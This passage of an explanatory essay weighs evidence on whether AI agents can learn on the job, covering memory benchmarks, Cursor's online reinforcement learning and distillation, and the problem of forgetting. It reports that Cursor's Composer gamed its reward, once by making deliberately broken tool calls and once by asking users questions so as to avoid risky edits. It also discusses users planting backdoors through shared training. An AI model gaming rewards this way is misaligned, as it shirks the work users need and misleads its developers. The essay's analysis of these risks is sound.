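Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history in context beats dedicated memory systems. The full history did beat the notepad and ACE, but Mem0 matched it at the same cost. GPT-5.4's result with the full history also has a wide margin of error, at 9.1 points either way.

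Even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. It clearly learned in sales forecasting and radio monitoring, where the agent has to remember transmitters that have gone silent, but it learned very little in poker, an unfamiliar codebase or studies of disease. Only older lessons can help on the first task after each change in the environment, and both GPT-5.4 with its full history and ACE gained almost nothing on those tasks. What they had learned was therefore mostly useful under the conditions in which they had learned it.

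*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with different memory designs on two kinds of task series, covering coding, research and reasoning. In the first kind, later tasks were designed to reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. In the second, nothing guaranteed such reuse. The memory designs performed clearly differently on the first kind. On the second, and on separate held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes did harm. Agents can evidently reuse experience when a later task contains part of an earlier one, which is a very near form of transfer.

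*Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) points out that memory can do harm because a record of past work doesn't show whether a lesson is correct, general or still up to date. It proposes checking lessons by probing the environment, which raised rewards on Asawa and colleagues' benchmark and reduced the agents' costs.

Ordinary work has fewer built-in connections between tasks. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 40 tasks in a single session, drawn from existing tests for personal assistants and coding agents. The agents kept their conversation and files from one task to the next. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded about as often as when they started each task afresh, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate fell by 5.9 percentage points on average. All three wrote 20 to 60 per cent fewer tokens, partly because they reused scripts and already had information about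 the code from earlier tasks.

Reuse also carried mistakes forward. One agent wrote a script that fetched a user's contacts but stopped at 130, and later tasks reused it. Across 1,574 runs, those using scripts with a fixed limit like this succeeded 77.2 per cent of the time, compared with 86.7 per cent for those using scripts that checked whether they had retrieved everything.

Patel's first premise is therefore true to a modest degree. Agents learn from experience within one environment, though this often saves them effort without raising their success rate. These tests kept the weights fixed, so they don't show how much an agent could learn if its weights were updated.

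### Do the lessons have to reach the weights?

Some of Patel's critics think that a model can learn on the job well enough without new weights. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responds to the saxophone example by saying that a model's notes can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, with far more available on request, and that the model can also write its own tools and retry from the same state any number of times. Mowshowitz suggests that Patel could teach a model his style by putting a set of edited examples into its context. According to a post in the newsletter Interconnects, further scaling of existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning.

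People who build these systems disagree too. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever sides with Patel, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is some evidence that the problem is easier than it looks. Sholto Douglas, also of Anthropic, predicted that a satisfying solution would arrive in 2026. In August 2026, Patel was still describing continual learning as a future development.

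A longer context is not enough by itself. When Froger and colleagues let the coding agents keep up to 900,000 tokens of history, instead of summarizing it as it neared 200,000, all three models scored 4.3 to 15.1 points lower than when they did each task separately.

Training the model to work in long sessions helped more. Froger and colleagues gave Muse Glimmer-30B a saved session of about 100,000 tokens and trained it by reinforcement learning on the next six tasks. The reward for each task depended on its own result and on the results of later ones. All the training tasks were for personal assistants, but the skill of using a long history well apparently carried over to coding. The model scored 6.0 points lower when it worked on coding tasks in one long session than when it started each task afresh. The drop was 21.9 points for a version that had practised tasks from the same collection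 one at a time.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection to relying on context. Language models get many of their abilities by imitating human text, and he argues that imitation cannot teach continual learning. Studying a new subject for a year changes a person's brain, whereas a model with fixed weights would have to reproduce the effects of that year from its notes. Froger and colleagues' result partly answers this objection, because they used reinforcement learning instead of imitation, but a session of a few dozen tasks is much less demanding than a year of study.

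Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, who work on reinforcement learning, argue that the world is so much larger than any model that training before release cannot cover everything, so a system does better if it keeps learning about the part of the world it is in. This is a good reason to expect learning after release to remain useful. It leaves open where a system has to store what it learns, since an agent that reads through a new codebase is also adapting to its surroundings.

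Individual copies may never need to learn as people do, because developers can train each new version on the experience of the last. In a comment on Patel's June post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, describes a gradual transition in which developers add a training run every week, and eventually every day, using a growing share of data from real work. He gives even odds that AI will learn on the job as people do by the end of 2028, while Patel's date for even odds is 2032.

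Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, suggests that people learn at work mostly by noticing when something went well or badly, which resembles reinforcement learning. In his view, AI systems judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each experience, but these are differences of degree.

Many copies can make up for slow learning. A commenter on Patel's December post imagines AI systems that need about a thousand times as much data as a person to learn a skill, but have tens of thousands of copies collecting it. If a person needs 100 examples, the AI needs 100,000, which 10,000 copies can supply by collecting ten each. The commenter adds that this wouldn't work for learning to win a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

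### One model trained on everybody's sessions

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, already trains shared models on the experience of many users. Its Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or rejects it. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

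They explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose the model should make a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. The company can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

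which is above zero only when p is above 0.25. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and the acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives about 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. The model had mostly learned when not to interrupt.

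Cursor now trains Composer, its coding agent, in a similar way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle, which takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. It turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. It uses the rewards to update the model's weights.
4. It tests the new version for losses of ability and releases it if the results are good.

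People who use Cursor's Auto setting, which chooses a model for them, can therefore receive new weights several times a day. In tests that gave different versions to different users, the training made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the code. It also reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 per cent and delays by 10.3 per cent.

These gains are small, but they support Patel's second premise in one important case. The copies send back records of their work, and Cursor trains one set of weights on all the records, so nobody has to merge models that have learned different things. This is close to the case in which Hinton's hopes for sharing between copies seemed most plausible. Frequent updates also keep the training data close to what the current model would write. But all of Composer's users want help with code, so the lessons from helping them are easier to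 combine than lessons from helping a lawyer and a nurse.

Training on user feedback can also reinforce the wrong behavior. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to escape the penalty for failure by making a broken call when it was likely to fail a task. Later it learned to avoid penalties for risky edits by asking the user a question instead, and it edited much less until Cursor changed the reward.

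Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use than in simulated training, because users notice when they don't get what they need. They add that if the reward reflects what users want, a higher reward means a better model. Both examples show that this condition is hard to meet, because the company's rules determine which responses count and how much. Users can also be mistaken. A programmer may keep an edit for months without noticing a security hole in it, and the model would count as successful.

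### From a hint to a change in the weights

A reward for a whole session is a blunt way to teach a particular lesson. An agent may make hundreds of correct tool calls and one call to a tool that doesn't exist, and the mistake will hardly affect its final reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, describes a more precise method, in which the model acts as its own teacher:

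1. Cursor finds the turn in a session where the model made the mistake.
2. It inserts a short hint at that point, such as a reminder of which tools are available.
3. The same model, with the hint in its context, computes new probabilities for that turn.
4. Training moves the probabilities of the model without the hint towards these.

Suppose the model gave the missing tool a probability of 0.6, and the reminder reduces this to 0.05. Training then lowers the probability the model gives that tool without the reminder, which moves the reminder's effect from the context into the weights. Cursor applies this on-policy distillation only to the turn in question and combines it with ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole session.

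Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) calls the model with the hint a "privileged teacher". This teacher doesn't need to be larger than the student, because the hint gives it better information. It is also as closely related to the student as a teacher can be, and that closeness mattered a great deal when developers merged specialists.

The same method could combine written lessons from many copies. A developer could place each lesson in the teacher's context where it applies, and train a single student on them all. Cursor has used hints to correct behaviors ranging from coding style to how Composer communicates, but it doesn't report how much they contributed to the improvement in Composer 2.5. The method also depends on finding a hint that works. If no written instructions could get a model to do something, as Patel claims about playing the saxophone, the teacher with the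 hint would be no better than the student.

### Learning new material without losing old behavior

Repeated updates can make a model forget what it learned earlier. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes how the company trained Qwen3-8B on internal documents to make an assistant for its staff. The model learned facts from the documents but became much worse at following instructions. Adding conversations written by the original Qwen3-8B to the training data reduced the damage but didn't prevent it, and LoRA didn't prevent it either.

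The researchers then tried to restore the lost behavior by on-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, much as GLM-5 learns from its own earlier versions. They used general chat prompts, none about the company. The table shows percentage scores on questions about the company and on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Company questions | Following instructions |
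|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70% documents and 30% conversations | 36 | 79 |
| The same, then taught by the original | 41 | 83 |

Distillation recovered four of the six points the model had lost in instruction following during the mixed training, and its company knowledge score also rose. Thinking Machines suggests alternating between the two kinds of training, so that a model could keep learning new material and then recover its earlier behavior. The experiment covers only one such cycle, after which the model still answered fewer than half of the company questions correctly.

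Distilling from an older version can also reverse improvements, since it doesn't separate them from other changes in behavior. If the model had learned on the job to answer customers more briefly, distilling from the original on similar prompts would probably bring back the longer answers. A developer has to choose prompts that restore what the model lost without undoing what it learned.

Thinking Machines also found that training a model on its own earlier output doesn't reliably protect it. Qwen3-32B got worse at following instructions after the company fine-tuned it on its own replies. Any limited sample differs by chance from the model's usual behavior, so the first updates change the model slightly, and the remaining replies then come from an earlier version of it. Distillation avoids this mismatch because the student keeps writing new attempts while the teacher stays fixed. The Qwen3-32B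 result is a difficulty for Huan and colleagues' revised explanation, which credits training on a model's own text.

### Separate companies and different jobs

Much of what people learn at work applies only locally. Patel describes a biologist who decides whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. He argues that the right judgment depends on how that laboratory prepares its slides, in reply to an AI researcher who told the biologist that a model could easily learn the task. A model would need separate training for this task and for the laboratory's next small tasks. Combining the experience of two laboratories might even make the model worse at both, unless it can tell from the context whose slides it is seeing.

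Some local knowledge is also private. A company would not want its prices or unreleased code to reach a competitor through shared weights. Patel expects AI companies to offer discounts to customers who allow training on their sessions, and perhaps to withhold their best models from those who refuse. A customer could instead have its own version of the weights, but then what that version learned wouldn't reach other customers unless the developer later merged the versions.

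Separate versions can also be expensive to run. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 uses its hardware efficiently only when it writes more than 2,400 pieces of text at once. A large company might generate that much work, but a single user with personal weights might pay a hundred times more per unit of computing. Small additions to shared weights would avoid much of this cost if they can hold enough of what the model learns. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, so the company closest to what Patel describes is also considering more separation.

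Sharing also creates a security problem. Patel asks how a developer could stop users from planting a backdoor, a hidden behavior that they can trigger later. Filtering the sessions may not be enough, since traits can pass between related models through data that looks harmless. If the weights change every day, a single safety test before release is also weaker evidence about the model people are using a month later. Patel therefore proposes monthly or quarterly inspections, and argues against locking in safety rules now.

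Each additional copy probably adds less than the one before. Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand to learn less. If a problem comes up once in 10,000 working days, a person who works 250 days a year would meet it about once in 40 years, while 10,000 copies would meet it about once a day. Pooling is very useful for such rare problems, but the ten-thousandth copy adds little to what the others have learned about common ones.

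Patel's third premise, that lessons from one job help with others, has the least support. Cursor's figures come from a single kind of work. Asawa and colleagues tested agents on related tasks, as did Shu and colleagues, and lessons often failed to carry over when conditions changed. Xi and colleagues' agents improved far more in the environment where they had practised than in others. Froger and colleagues' training did carry over from personal-assistant tasks to coding, but the skill it taught, working in a long session, is useful in many jobs.

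The evidence therefore supports the idea that a shared model can steadily improve at work many of its copies already do, especially when users' reactions are a good guide to quality. It is not enough to support Patel's prediction of a rapid advance towards superintelligence. A direct test would train one model on records from many occupations and another on the same amount of data from a few, then compare how quickly each learns an occupation new to both.
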